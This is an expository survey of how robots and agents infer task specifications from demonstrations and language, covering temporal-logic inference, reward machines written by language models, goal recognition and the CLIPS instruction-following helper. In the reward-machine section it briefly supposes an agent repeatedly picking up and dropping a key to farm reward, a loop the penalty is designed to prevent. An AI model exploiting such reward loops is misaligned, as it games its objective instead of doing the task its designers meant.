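A robot learning to set a dinner table can produce the example it needs. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot chooses an execution whose probability of being acceptable is as close as possible to one half, carries it out and asks the teacher to judge it. To test whether the fork must go down before the spoon, it would put the spoon down first. If the teacher accepts this, the robot has better evidence than it would get from ten more demonstrations with the fork first.

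In simulations with the same total number of executions, questions led to more accurate posteriors than demonstrations alone, and the gap widened as the number of executions grew. The posteriors from demonstrations alone were still about as confident. The researchers suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations push the system towards formulas that are too strict.

They then had people teach a real robot, each giving two demonstrations and three answers. Twenty-one people taught it to place five objects, with the plates and the bowl in a fixed order. The true formula was ranked most probable for 14 of them, and for another four the top formula differed from the true one by one clause. Six others taught a version of the task in which the cutlery was optional and the small plate was forbidden, and the true formula was ranked first for only two of them. The robot still set the table correctly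 in every final test, so a formula can be wrong without causing a mistake in the setting where the robot learned it.

### Comparing people with random behaviour

If the only way to the plants leads past a lamp, everyone who waters them passes the lamp, and counting clauses would double the likelihood of "visit the lamp" each time. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by using a model of the environment's dynamics, or what each action does in each state. It applies the *maximum-entropy* principle, which assumes as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond how often they succeed.

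Let p be the share of n demonstrations that satisfy a formula, and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. With every formula equally likely beforehand, the posterior is approximately

P(φ | demonstrations) ∝ exp(n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))])

and it is zero if p is less than q. The expression in square brackets measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from that of random behaviour. If every demonstration satisfies the formula, the right-hand side reduces to (1/q)ⁿ.

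Random actions that reach the plants always pass the lamp, so adding "visit the lamp" to "water the plants" leaves q unchanged and gives the rule no extra weight. If random actions satisfy a rule 90% of the time, ten demonstrations multiply its weight by only 2.9. If they satisfy it half the time, the factor is 1,024 again. Counting clauses thus gives the same answer as this method when random actions would satisfy each clause half the time, independently of the other clauses.

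The fork and spoon are such a case, since random placement puts the fork first half the time. Modeling the dynamics makes it possible to discount a coincidence that the room would cause for anyone, but not one that comes from a person's habits.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. The robot started with two rules, to avoid lava and to reach a recharging tile. From five demonstrations and 930 candidate formulas, it inferred the missing rule, that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. This rule takes effect partway through the task, so the dinner-table template could express it only with an extra proposition. The search took about 95 seconds and returned the single most probable formula.

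The method handles accidents poorly because it effectively assumes that the demonstrator could foresee them. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) corrects this by assuming that the demonstrator can respond only to what has already happened. In one example, an agent heads for a recharging tile, is blown off course and fails. The older method ranked the agent's true objective below having no objective at all, while the new one ranked it first among the formulas compared.

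They also compared eight formulas on six demonstrations, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping. The true formula came out about 160,000 times as likely as the next most likely one, which left out the lava. But the researchers chose the eight formulas themselves, and they say that finding candidates and setting good priors are unsolved problems.

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), also compares demonstrations with random behaviour. It measures a violation by how many time steps one would have to delete for the formula to hold, so touching the rug once counts for less than standing on it all day. The method searches for formulas that balance the size of the violation against complexity, and it does not produce a posterior.

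All these methods assume the recorded propositions are correct. If a sensor misses the plate touching the table, a perfect demonstration looks like a violation. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for a limited number of wrong truth values in each trace. They list every trace that could have produced the recorded one, then look for the smallest formula that fits at least one trace from each list, allowing a set share of exceptions. The examples must include both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

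The method came closer to the true formulas than an existing one that assumes correct traces, but it didn't recover the exact formula in any of ten tests. In one system, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four tests, the method inferred that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied, which reverses the rule and omits the condition that the room is hot. Preferring the smallest formula tends to drop real conditions, whereas counting clauses tends to add false ones.

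### Adding words to demonstrations

Language could help with coincidences, because a person can say that the order doesn't matter. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) combines a written task description with demonstrations. Its hypotheses are *deterministic finite automata*, machines with a limited number of states that read a sequence of events and accept or reject it.

When the researchers asked a language model to write the whole automaton, the results looked almost random. They therefore asked it only whether particular sequences were acceptable.

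1. The system finds two of the smallest automata that fit the examples so far.
2. It picks a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects, such as "water, then recharge".
3. The language model reads the task description and answers "yes", "no" or "unsure".
4. A "yes" or "no" becomes a new example. After "unsure", the system asks about another sequence.

The demonstrations supply examples too. Suppose the current automaton requires only reaching a recharging tile, but the demonstrator walked around the lava instead of taking the shortcut through it. The detour would be less surprising if the shortcut were forbidden, so the system tries labelling the shortcut as unacceptable. It scores each automaton by

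−log P(demonstrations | automaton) + λ × size

and keeps the one with the lowest score. This is the same as choosing the most probable automaton under a prior that falls exponentially with size, with λ setting how fast.

The experiment used the lava, recharging and drying rules, two demonstrations and Mixtral-8x7B, a language model far behind today's. Without querying the language model, the system never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one within the allotted rounds. But even when the description stated all three rules, the system still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations to find a good automaton. In other runs, the description left out the drying rule, and the better version of the system could largely make up for this from the demonstrations.

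Letting the model answer "unsure" clearly helped. Without that option, it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer, which produced automata with rules that neither the words nor the examples supported. Many runs found exactly the right automaton, and others ended with one that was almost indistinguishable from it in that grid.

Language removed some invented rules, but the experiment didn't test a habit like putting the fork first. In principle, one answer from the language model could remove it. If the description is "put out the cutlery in any order", the model can answer that spoon-then-fork is acceptable, and the system will then reject every automaton that forbids that order. If the description is only "put out the cutlery", the model may well be unsure, and the system has to rely on the demonstrations.

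Silence about a rule is hard to interpret, because the speaker may have left the rule out as irrelevant or forgotten it, as with the drying rule. A pragmatic listener could treat silence as weak evidence that no rule exists. Suppose someone who cared about the fork would mention it nine times in ten, while someone without the rule would never mention it. Silence then divides the odds of the rule by ten. Under clause counting, ten demonstrations with the fork first would multiply those odds by 1,024, so they would still end up about 102 times higher than they started.

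## Reward machines written from task descriptions

The automata that L\*LM infers accept or reject a sequence of events. A *reward machine* is an automaton that also outputs a reward at every step, so a robot can learn from it by ordinary reinforcement learning. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* and developed it further in *Reward Machines* (2020).

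In its simple form, a reward machine has three parts.

- A finite set of states, U, which includes a start state and may include terminal states, where the task ends.
- A transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state. Here u is the current machine state and σ is the set of atomic propositions that are true at that step.
- A reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives a number.

The labelling function supplies σ. For "Water the plants, then lock the door, and stay off the rug", the machine needs four states: Start, Watered, Done and Failed. If a step fits more than one row of the table, the higher row applies.

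| Machine state | What happens in the step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The robot touches the rug | Failed | 0 |
| Start | The robot locks the door | Failed | 0 |
| Start | The robot finishes watering | Watered | 0 |
| Watered | The robot touches the rug | Failed | 0 |
| Watered | The robot locks the door | Done | 1 |
| Start or Watered | Anything else | No change | 0 |

Done is a terminal state, so the ban on stepping on the rug ends when the robot locks the door, whereas the formula G ¬rug bans it forever. The machine can also include penalties of different sizes for different mistakes. A designer who thought the rug mattered less could subtract 0.3 from the reward for each step on it and let the robot continue the task.

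The 2020 version of the labelling function takes a whole step as input, including the action, so "locks the door" can mean turning the key. A door that is locked from the beginning then no longer causes the immediate failure it did with the temporal-logic formula. But the robot would have to unlock the door and lock it again to earn its reward, which is unlikely to be what the owner meant.

### One experience, several lessons

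Locking the door earns a reward of 1 in the Watered state and 0 in the Start state, so the reward depends on what the robot did earlier. Toro Icarte and colleagues restore the Markov property by pairing each environment state s with a machine state u. An action then leads from (s, u) to (s′, δᵤ(u, σ)), and the reward depends only on the current pair and the step. With 500 environment states, this machine produces 2,000 pairs, and a standard learning algorithm can treat each pair as a state. The same method handles the puddle that a Markov reward could not penalize, because a machine can enter a "wet wheels" state at the puddle and give a penalty on the rug only in that state.

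Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates a value q(s, u, a) for taking action a in each pair. After a step with reward r, it makes the update

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α × [r + γ × max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)]

where α is the learning rate, γ discounts future rewards, and the maximum is over the next action a′.

Suppose the robot locks the door while the plants are dry. It moves from Start to Failed and earns nothing. But the machine's table also shows that the same step would have earned 1 in the Watered state, so the robot can make two updates from one experience. With a learning rate α of 0.5 and all values starting at zero, the value of locking the door in the Watered state rises to 0.5, although the robot has never watered a plant.

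The 2018 algorithm keeps a separate set of values for each machine state, while the 2020 one puts them all in a single function. When the values fit in a table, the two make identical updates and converge on an optimal policy, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every state. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points. With the extra updates, the robot learned to complete about nine laps in 1,000 steps, while the same learning algorithm without them did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps.

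These updates assume that the machine and the labels are right. If the table omits the rug, the robot learns to ignore the rug in every machine state at once.

### From a prompt to a machine

Writing a reward machine by hand takes expertise. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (*ARM-FM*, 2025) use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to write one from a description of the task and a picture of the environment. They used GPT-4o for every task except 1,000 from one grid-world benchmark, for which they used open models.

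1. One copy of the model writes a machine and another criticizes it, for several rounds. A person can take the critic's place.
2. The model writes a short Python function for each event, such as "has_key", that returns true or false. Together, these functions form the labelling function.
3. The model writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". An *embedding*, which is a list of numbers that represents meaning, places similar instructions close together.
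4. An agent learns a policy whose inputs are the environment state and the embedding for the current machine state.

In one grid-world puzzle, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a square. The reward machine GPT-4o wrote gives 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the door and 1 for the square, and subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key before the door is open. Without that penalty, the agent could collect 0.2 repeatedly by picking up the key and dropping it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that the machine's rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop in the machine yields a net gain and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing.

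On three long grid-world puzzles, an agent with a reward machine earned nearly the maximum reward. The same agent made no progress without the machine, nor did an agent with a curiosity bonus, nor did a language model that chose actions directly. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent with a machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the comparison agent made little progress. Machines also raised the success rate on most tasks with simulated robot arms. Each result is an average of only three training runs, but the differences on the puzzles were very large.

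In all these experiments, the agent's reward was the sum of the reward machine's output and the environment's own reward. The environment already rewarded the correct final outcome, and the machine helped the agent reach it. The results are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o can break a task into useful steps, but much weaker evidence that the machine it writes captures the objective. When someone gives a household robot an instruction, the machine would have to capture the objective by itself, because there is no separate, correct reward to add.

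The machines printed in the paper suggest that this matters. The diamond machine lists rewards for stone, iron and diamond on transitions out of the start state, but it has no such transitions, so as printed it would give a reward only for wood. This may be a misprint. In a puzzle with two locked doors, the machine gives a reward of 0.3 and finishes when the agent enters the last room, so it can't give the reward of 1 listed for picking up a ball there. The code that detects the last room checks only whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, which would be wrong in any building with a different layout.

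People also corrected some of the machines. In one puzzle, GPT-4o had overlooked that the agent might drop the key. In another, the rewards it wrote were too sparse, and a person suggested adding rewards for crossing doors or entering new rooms. For all the robot-arm tasks, a person rescaled the rewards because the robot would grasp an object and then not move it. The diamond machine and the simplest puzzles needed no correction.

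Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once to test whether language helps an agent transfer what it has learned. The agent kept a high success rate only when it had both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. In another test, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third without more training when given a new machine whose steps resembled ones it knew. They report a single example, which shows that such transfer can happen but not how often.

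Of the open models that wrote reward machines for the 1,000 benchmark tasks, the larger ones did better, and one was better at writing valid machines than at writing the labelling code. Another language model did the grading, so the exact scores are hard to rely on.

### Labels from pictures

The Python functions in ARM-FM read the simulator's internal variables, such as what the agent is carrying. A real robot has to rely on camera images instead. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the propositions and the machine, and a *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text, judges when each proposition holds. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B does both jobs.

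The language model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes one shared set of propositions. It then divides each task into independent parts and writes a small machine for each part, and the system combines these machines. Parac, Ardon and colleagues ran this ten times for each of twelve tasks. In every run, the propositions covered everything the tasks required, and in 114 of the 120 runs the machine was equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed, for example because they allowed two next states for the same event, and software can detect that kind of error. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were correct. When it had to write a whole machine at once, without dividing the task, it failed every time on three of the four robot-arm tasks.

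The labels were less reliable. They were over 99% accurate in a simple grid world and in a 3D room where the agent collects objects. But in a simulated scene with a robot arm, a drawer, a window and a cube, accuracy varied widely:

| Proposition | Share of images where it is true | Accuracy of the model's labels | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer is unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 48.2% |
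| The window is unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| The drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| The window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| The cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 83.0% |

For the open window, the model did worse than always answering "no". Its precision implies that a "yes" multiplies the odds that the window is open by only about 1.3, compared with over 200 for a "yes" about the cube.

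A single wrong label can cause lasting errors because its effect persists in the reward machine's state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot gives one patch of worthless pyrite a 60% chance of being gold. If it treats its best guess as fact, digging there moves the machine to the "has gold" state, and the robot heads to the depot with pyrite.

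Keeping the 60% as a probability helps but is not enough. If the robot digs in the same patch three times and treats each dig as an independent chance, its estimated probability of having gold rises from 60% to 84% and then 94%, though it is still digging up pyrite. Li and colleagues point out that repeated errors from the same model are correlated. One of their alternatives predicts the machine state directly from the whole history instead of combining separate guesses about each proposition.

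RM-VLM keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it with

P_new(u′) ∝ Σ P_old(u) × P(the machine moves from u to u′, and the model gives these labels)

where the sum is over the previous machine states u. The last term combines how often the model mislabels each proposition with what is physically possible. For instance, every object in the grid world has both a colour and a shape. Suppose the task is to reach a red object, and the model reports "red" but no shape. In the paper's worked example, the probability that the agent is still in the start state remains 94%. If the model reports "red" and "circle", the probability that it has finished is 84%. The update still treats errors at different steps as independent, and someone has to measure the error rates on examples with known labels.

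To measure how much labelling errors reduce performance, Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained policies with the model's labels and with correct ones. The table gives success rates for the robot arm.

| Task | Labels treated as correct | Probabilities over machine states | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
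| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Part of the gain in the middle column comes from richer reward machines, which include facts such as the need to unlock a drawer before opening it. Using probabilities made up for nearly all the labelling errors, except when the robot had to recognize a closed drawer and window. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on that task with the model's labels, but did worse on the two cube tasks. In the grid world and the 3D room, replacing the model's labels with correct ones made almost no difference.

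Even rare labeling errors add up over a long task. When the researchers flipped 2% of the correct labels at random in the grid world's hardest ordering task, a robot that treated every label as correct lost track of the true machine state in 46% of episodes. Its success rate was 55%, compared with 79% for a robot that kept probabilities.

On all twelve tasks, RM-VLM beat methods that asked a vision-language model to judge the whole task. For example, it put the cube in the drawer 87% of the time, while the best of the other methods succeeded 6% of the time. But all the RM-VLM policies used reward machines and propositions that experts had written. The researchers measured the language model's errors separately and did not train a policy on the machines it wrote, so the success rates don't reflect any errors in the structure of those machines.

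### A wrong machine or a wrong label

Suppose the household robot crosses the rug, waters the plants and locks the door, and its machine ends in Done instead of Failed. The machine may lack a transition for the rug, or the labelling function may have missed the moment when the robot touched it. A person can tell which by writing down what really happened at each step and running the machine on that record. If it still ends in Done, the machine's structure is wrong, and the prompt may need rewriting. If it ends in Failed, the label was wrong, and the robot may need a camera that can see the rug.

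The probabilities in RM-VLM only help with errors in perception, because they describe which state of a single machine the robot is in. If that machine has no transition for the rug, RM-VLM can give Done a probability close to 1 even when the machine misrepresents what the owner wanted. Like the translators that return one formula, ARM-FM and RM-VLM return one machine and no posterior over possible machines.

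Asking the language model for several machines and comparing them might reveal some uncertainty, but the machines can agree even when the instruction is ambiguous. One of RM-VLM's commands, "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", is ambiguous in the same way as "Go to the bank, then the store". The language model's machine matched the expert's in all ten runs, but other users might mean something different by "then".

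A robot's own attempts can provide evidence about the structure. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn a machine without any language, from traces that the environment marks as successful, failed or unfinished. Their system, Prob-IRM, looks for the machine with the lowest score:

score = length of the machine + penalties for the traces it doesn't explain

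Traces with more certain labels have more influence. As an invented example, suppose that adding a rule about the rug would increase the length by 4, and that each failure the current machine can't explain carries a penalty of 1. After three failures, leaving the rule out still scores lower, so the system in effect treats the failures as labelling errors. After five, adding the rule scores lower. This works well if labelling errors are scattered, but if a camera makes the same mistake every time, the system may add a false rule to explain it.

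Prob-IRM learns a new machine whenever a trace probably contradicts the current one. It performed about as well as methods with handwritten machines, and better than a neural network that had to learn its own memory. An earlier version, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), worked only in environments with discrete states.

Prob-IRM can revise a wrong machine, but it needs an environment that signals success and failure, which an instruction alone doesn't provide. It also keeps only the lowest-scoring machine, whereas in their work on planning with uncertain specifications, Shah and colleagues compile a whole posterior over temporal-logic formulas into one machine.

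## Choosing among a fixed list of goals: from plan recognition to a helper that takes instructions

A designer can list a few goals that a person might have and let the system infer which one the person is pursuing, instead of describing how the task should unfold. A goal is usually the set of end states in which certain facts are true. For "Water the plants, then lock the door, and stay off the rug", it would be every state in which the plants are watered and the door is locked. This goal omits the order of the tasks and the requirement to stay off the rug, since any route to such a state counts as success.

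Researchers call this inference *goal recognition* or *plan recognition*. Most of their work uses observed actions as evidence, without any language.

### Comparing the costs of plans

Early plan recognizers usually relied on a handwritten library of plans for each goal. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a *planner*, a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. The designer describes what each action requires and what it changes, and the planner generates plans from that description. A goal stays on the list only if one of its most efficient plans contains the observed actions in order, possibly with other actions in between.

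In one of their examples, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes all three observed actions, so it is the only word left.

This test assumes that people never waste a step. A small detour can eliminate every goal on the list, and the test can't rank the goals that survive. Ramírez and Geffner solved both problems a year later in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. For each goal G, the planner finds the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions O and the cost of the best plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

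P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

This is Boltzmann choice between the two plans, and Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the goals.

Suppose a robot watches its owner cross a room laid out as a grid, where each move north, south, east or west costs 1. The plants are four squares north of her, and the door is four squares north and three squares east. The plants and the door start out equally likely to be her goal, and β is 1.

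| Her moves so far | Cost of reaching the plants with / without these moves | Cost of reaching the door with / without these moves | Probability of plants | Probability of door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 / 6 | 7 / 7 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| North, east | 6 / 4 | 7 / 7 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| North, east, west | 6 / 4 | 9 / 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first move is on a shortest path to each goal, but it is stronger evidence for the plants. If she were heading for the plants, starting in any other direction would add two moves, whereas she could start towards the door by going east without adding any. After the third move, she has wasted two steps whichever goal she has, so the goals are tied. The 2009 method would have kept both goals after the first move, dropped the plants after the second and dropped the door after the third.

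The formula is an approximation because it compares only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many equally good ones exist. There are 35 shortest routes to the door, and 10 of them begin with north, then east. Someone choosing among them at random would make those two moves 29% of the time, but the formula gives 50%. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and argue that the approximation is reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost.

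They tested the method on six kinds of problem with between 2 and 20 candidate goals, always including the true one. With an exact planner and at least half of the actions visible, the true goal was always among the most probable. In a spelling task with 20 candidate words, an average of six words tied for first when only a tenth of the actions were visible. Each case of that task required solving 40 planning problems, which took the exact planner 20 to 35 minutes on the computers of the time. A fast, greedy planner took less than a minute, but with half the actions visible, it ranked the true word first only 54% of the time.

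### Temporal goals and learned models

The candidate goals can be temporal-logic formulas instead of end states. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) uses such formulas and allows an action to have several possible outcomes. Its list could contain both readings of "Go to the bank, then the store". An earlier version, *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2021), extends the cost-based probabilities to give a posterior over the formulas. Both versions recognized goals accurately in six test domains. But someone still has to write each candidate formula, whereas the system that learned to set a dinner table built its formulas from a template.

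Other researchers have replaced the planner. *GRAML* (2025) points out that planning-based methods need an expert to describe the environment by hand. *GRAIL* (2026) instead learns a policy for each goal by imitating recorded behaviour, so it can allow for people's systematic biases. If the owner always takes the long way round to the door, a learned policy can treat the detour as normal, while a planner would count it as evidence that the door is not the goal.

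*General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers environments and goal lists that change from one problem to the next. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) applies learned policies to groups of agents, using a search that can discard unpromising combinations without checking each one. These newer methods change how a system scores the listed goals or when it receives the list, but the system still chooses from the goals it is given.

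A language model can also score the list directly. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave models a formal description of a planning problem, a list of goals and some of the actions taken, but no worked examples. They compared the models with a method based on *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. This method ranks goals by the share of their landmarks already observed. The table shows how often the true goal was among those each method ranked highest.

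| Method | 10% of actions visible | 50% visible | All visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS leads in the first column partly because it named 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. With more actions visible, it named fewer goals and stayed accurate, while GPT-4o was about as accurate with every action visible as with a tenth of them.

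GPT-OSS, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's best model when the researchers ran the tests. The most likely explanation is that GPT-OSS reasoned more. It generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200. The prompt also told the models to give their scores before any explanation and did not tell them that some actions might be missing. GPT-5.4 would probably have done better with a better prompt and more time to reason.

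### A plan for two

People who want help usually speak as well as act. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe CLIPS, a helper that uses both as evidence. Its main test environment is a grid with four coloured gems, many of them behind locked doors. A person wants one of the gems, and a robot helper can fetch keys and unlock doors but can't pick up gems. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears.

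CLIPS assumes that the person produces words and actions in the following way.

1. The person has one of the four gems as a goal.
2. They work out a joint plan for themselves and the robot, which CLIPS models as Boltzmann choice between pairs of actions.
3. They carry out their own part of the plan and expect the robot to carry out the rest.
4. If they speak, they mention up to three important actions from the plan, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. These form a command in a simple formal language, for example "you hand me a key, where the key is red".
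5. They express the command in English.

A language model handles the last step. Given 18 examples of commands with English versions, it estimates the probability that someone would express a particular command c in the words u. Many commands could have led to the same words, so CLIPS sums over them:

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | π)

where π is the joint plan. The researchers deliberately used older models without instruction training, because those models spread their probabilities more widely and were less prone to overconfidence.

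The posterior over goals g and plans π combines the words with the person's actions at every step t:

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(words at t | π) × P(person's action at t | π)

### Why the robot's own actions don't count

The posterior should leave out the robot's own actions, even though the joint plan predicts them too. Suppose one gem is in the open and another is behind a door whose key the robot should fetch. Suppose also that the robot waits with probability 0.9 under the joint plan for the open gem and 0.1 under the plan for the locked gem. If the robot waits for two turns and counts this as evidence, it multiplies the odds of the open gem by 81. It would then conclude that the person doesn't need help and keep waiting, and each further turn would multiply the odds by nine again.

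In fact, the robot was waiting because it didn't yet know what to do, so its waiting is not evidence about the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues express this with the *do-operator*, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. do(a) means that someone set the action a from outside the model, so the action is not evidence about the causes that would normally produce it. The robot still accounts for how its actions have changed the grid. An outside observer watching two people follow a shared plan could use both people's actions as evidence, but a participant should use only the other person's.

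### Which red key?

In one test problem, the person says, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. The formal command doesn't specify which one, so the request fits any joint plan in which the robot hands over a red key. CLIPS inferred that the person was going for the yellow gem and needed Key 2.

The following numbers are invented to show how such an inference can work.

| Gem | What the robot does in the joint plan | Chance of the person's steps | Chance of the words | Posterior, steps only | Posterior, words only | Posterior, both |
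|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Brings Key 2 (red) | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Red | Brings Key 1 (red) | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Blue | Brings a blue key | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Green | Waits | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The person's steps fit the yellow and blue gems equally well, and the words fit the yellow and red gems equally well, so only the yellow gem fits both. A robot that took the words literally could bring any red key, including one useless for the door in the person's way.

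The same reasoning can fill in what a request leaves out. In another problem, the person asks for one red key, but two red doors stand between them and the gem, so CLIPS fetches two red keys.

CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaging over every goal that is still plausible and weighting each by its probability. It can therefore help without being sure of the goal. In one problem, any of three gems could be the target, but the same yellow key helps with all three. In another, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two, Door 2 and Door 3. CLIPS assigns the blue gem a higher probability than the green one, and the quickest plan for the blue gem uses Door 2, but opening that door would put the green gem out of reach. CLIPS opens Door 3, which leads to both gems. A version that picked one goal at random from the posterior and followed its plan opened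 Door 2 66% of the time.

### Gems, dinner tables and human raters

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gridworld problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the goals were chores such as setting the table or getting out ingredients. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot has to infer that it should bring three of each.

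The researchers also recruited 100 people to judge the gridworld problems. Each person saw 15 problems, selected the gems that seemed likely to be the goal, and chose which keys or doors the robot should deal with. The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal and the length of its plans relative to CLIPS's plans.

| Method | True goal, gridworld | Plan length, gridworld | True goal, household | Plan length, household |
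|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |

No method could have reached 1.00, because in some problems the evidence fits several goals equally well. A random guess among four gems would score 0.25, so the person's actions alone were almost useless in the gridworld. But adding them to the words raised the probability of the true gem from 0.55 to 0.74. CLIPS's goal probabilities also had a correlation of 0.93 with the human raters' average judgment, compared with 0.85 for the median rater.

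In one gridworld problem, the person took an inefficient route to the gem they wanted, and CLIPS clearly inferred the wrong gem and confidently helped with the wrong plan. In the main tests, the robot stopped updating its posterior once the person had spoken. When it kept updating as the person moved, it chose exactly the right keys and doors in all 30 problems.

These results are strong evidence that combining words with actions helps, at least when the model of the person is roughly right, but weaker evidence that the model is right about real people. The researchers designed the scenarios, including the instructions, based on communication they had seen in exploratory studies. The person the robot helped was simulated and followed a joint plan unless the robot was plainly not cooperating. The human raters judged these scenarios but gave no instructions themselves.

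### Newer models on similar problems

The GPT-4V result is dated, since it comes from a November 2023 preview of the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed the model a picture of each grid and gave it no worked examples. It often misread the picture, inventing labels for objects or failing to identify which gems were behind which doors. It reasoned more coherently about keys and doors, and the researchers suggested that a symbolic description of the grid might help such models.

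Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) later ran a similar test in *Theory of Mind in Action*. They adapted 16 of the CLIPS grids, wrote them out as text and combined them with 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete or ambiguous. They measured how often each model identified what the person wanted, and gave the same task to 52 people.

| | Basic prompt, two worked problems | Seven worked examples with reasoning, and extra rules |
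|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |

The people, who received much the same information as the models in the first column, were right 80% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 0.74 for CLIPS, because they count correct answers, while the CLIPS figure is the probability assigned to the true goal. The difference between 85% and 80% is only one scenario out of 20. Still, GPT-4o went from well below the human level to about the same level when the researchers changed the prompt, so a poor score on such a task may reflect the prompt as much as the model. All three models are also well behind current models.

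Neither CLIPS nor the models in this study could ask the person a question, which is what most people would do if they didn't know which key to bring. *When Contextual Inference Fails* gave somewhat newer models that option in its building task. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5, so asking was the better choice whenever the best guess had less than a 75% chance of being right. The natural guess about an incomplete instruction was always right with one speaker, but wrong for 8 of the 12 incomplete instructions with the other. A good player would soon stop questioning the first speaker and ask the second about every incomplete instruction.

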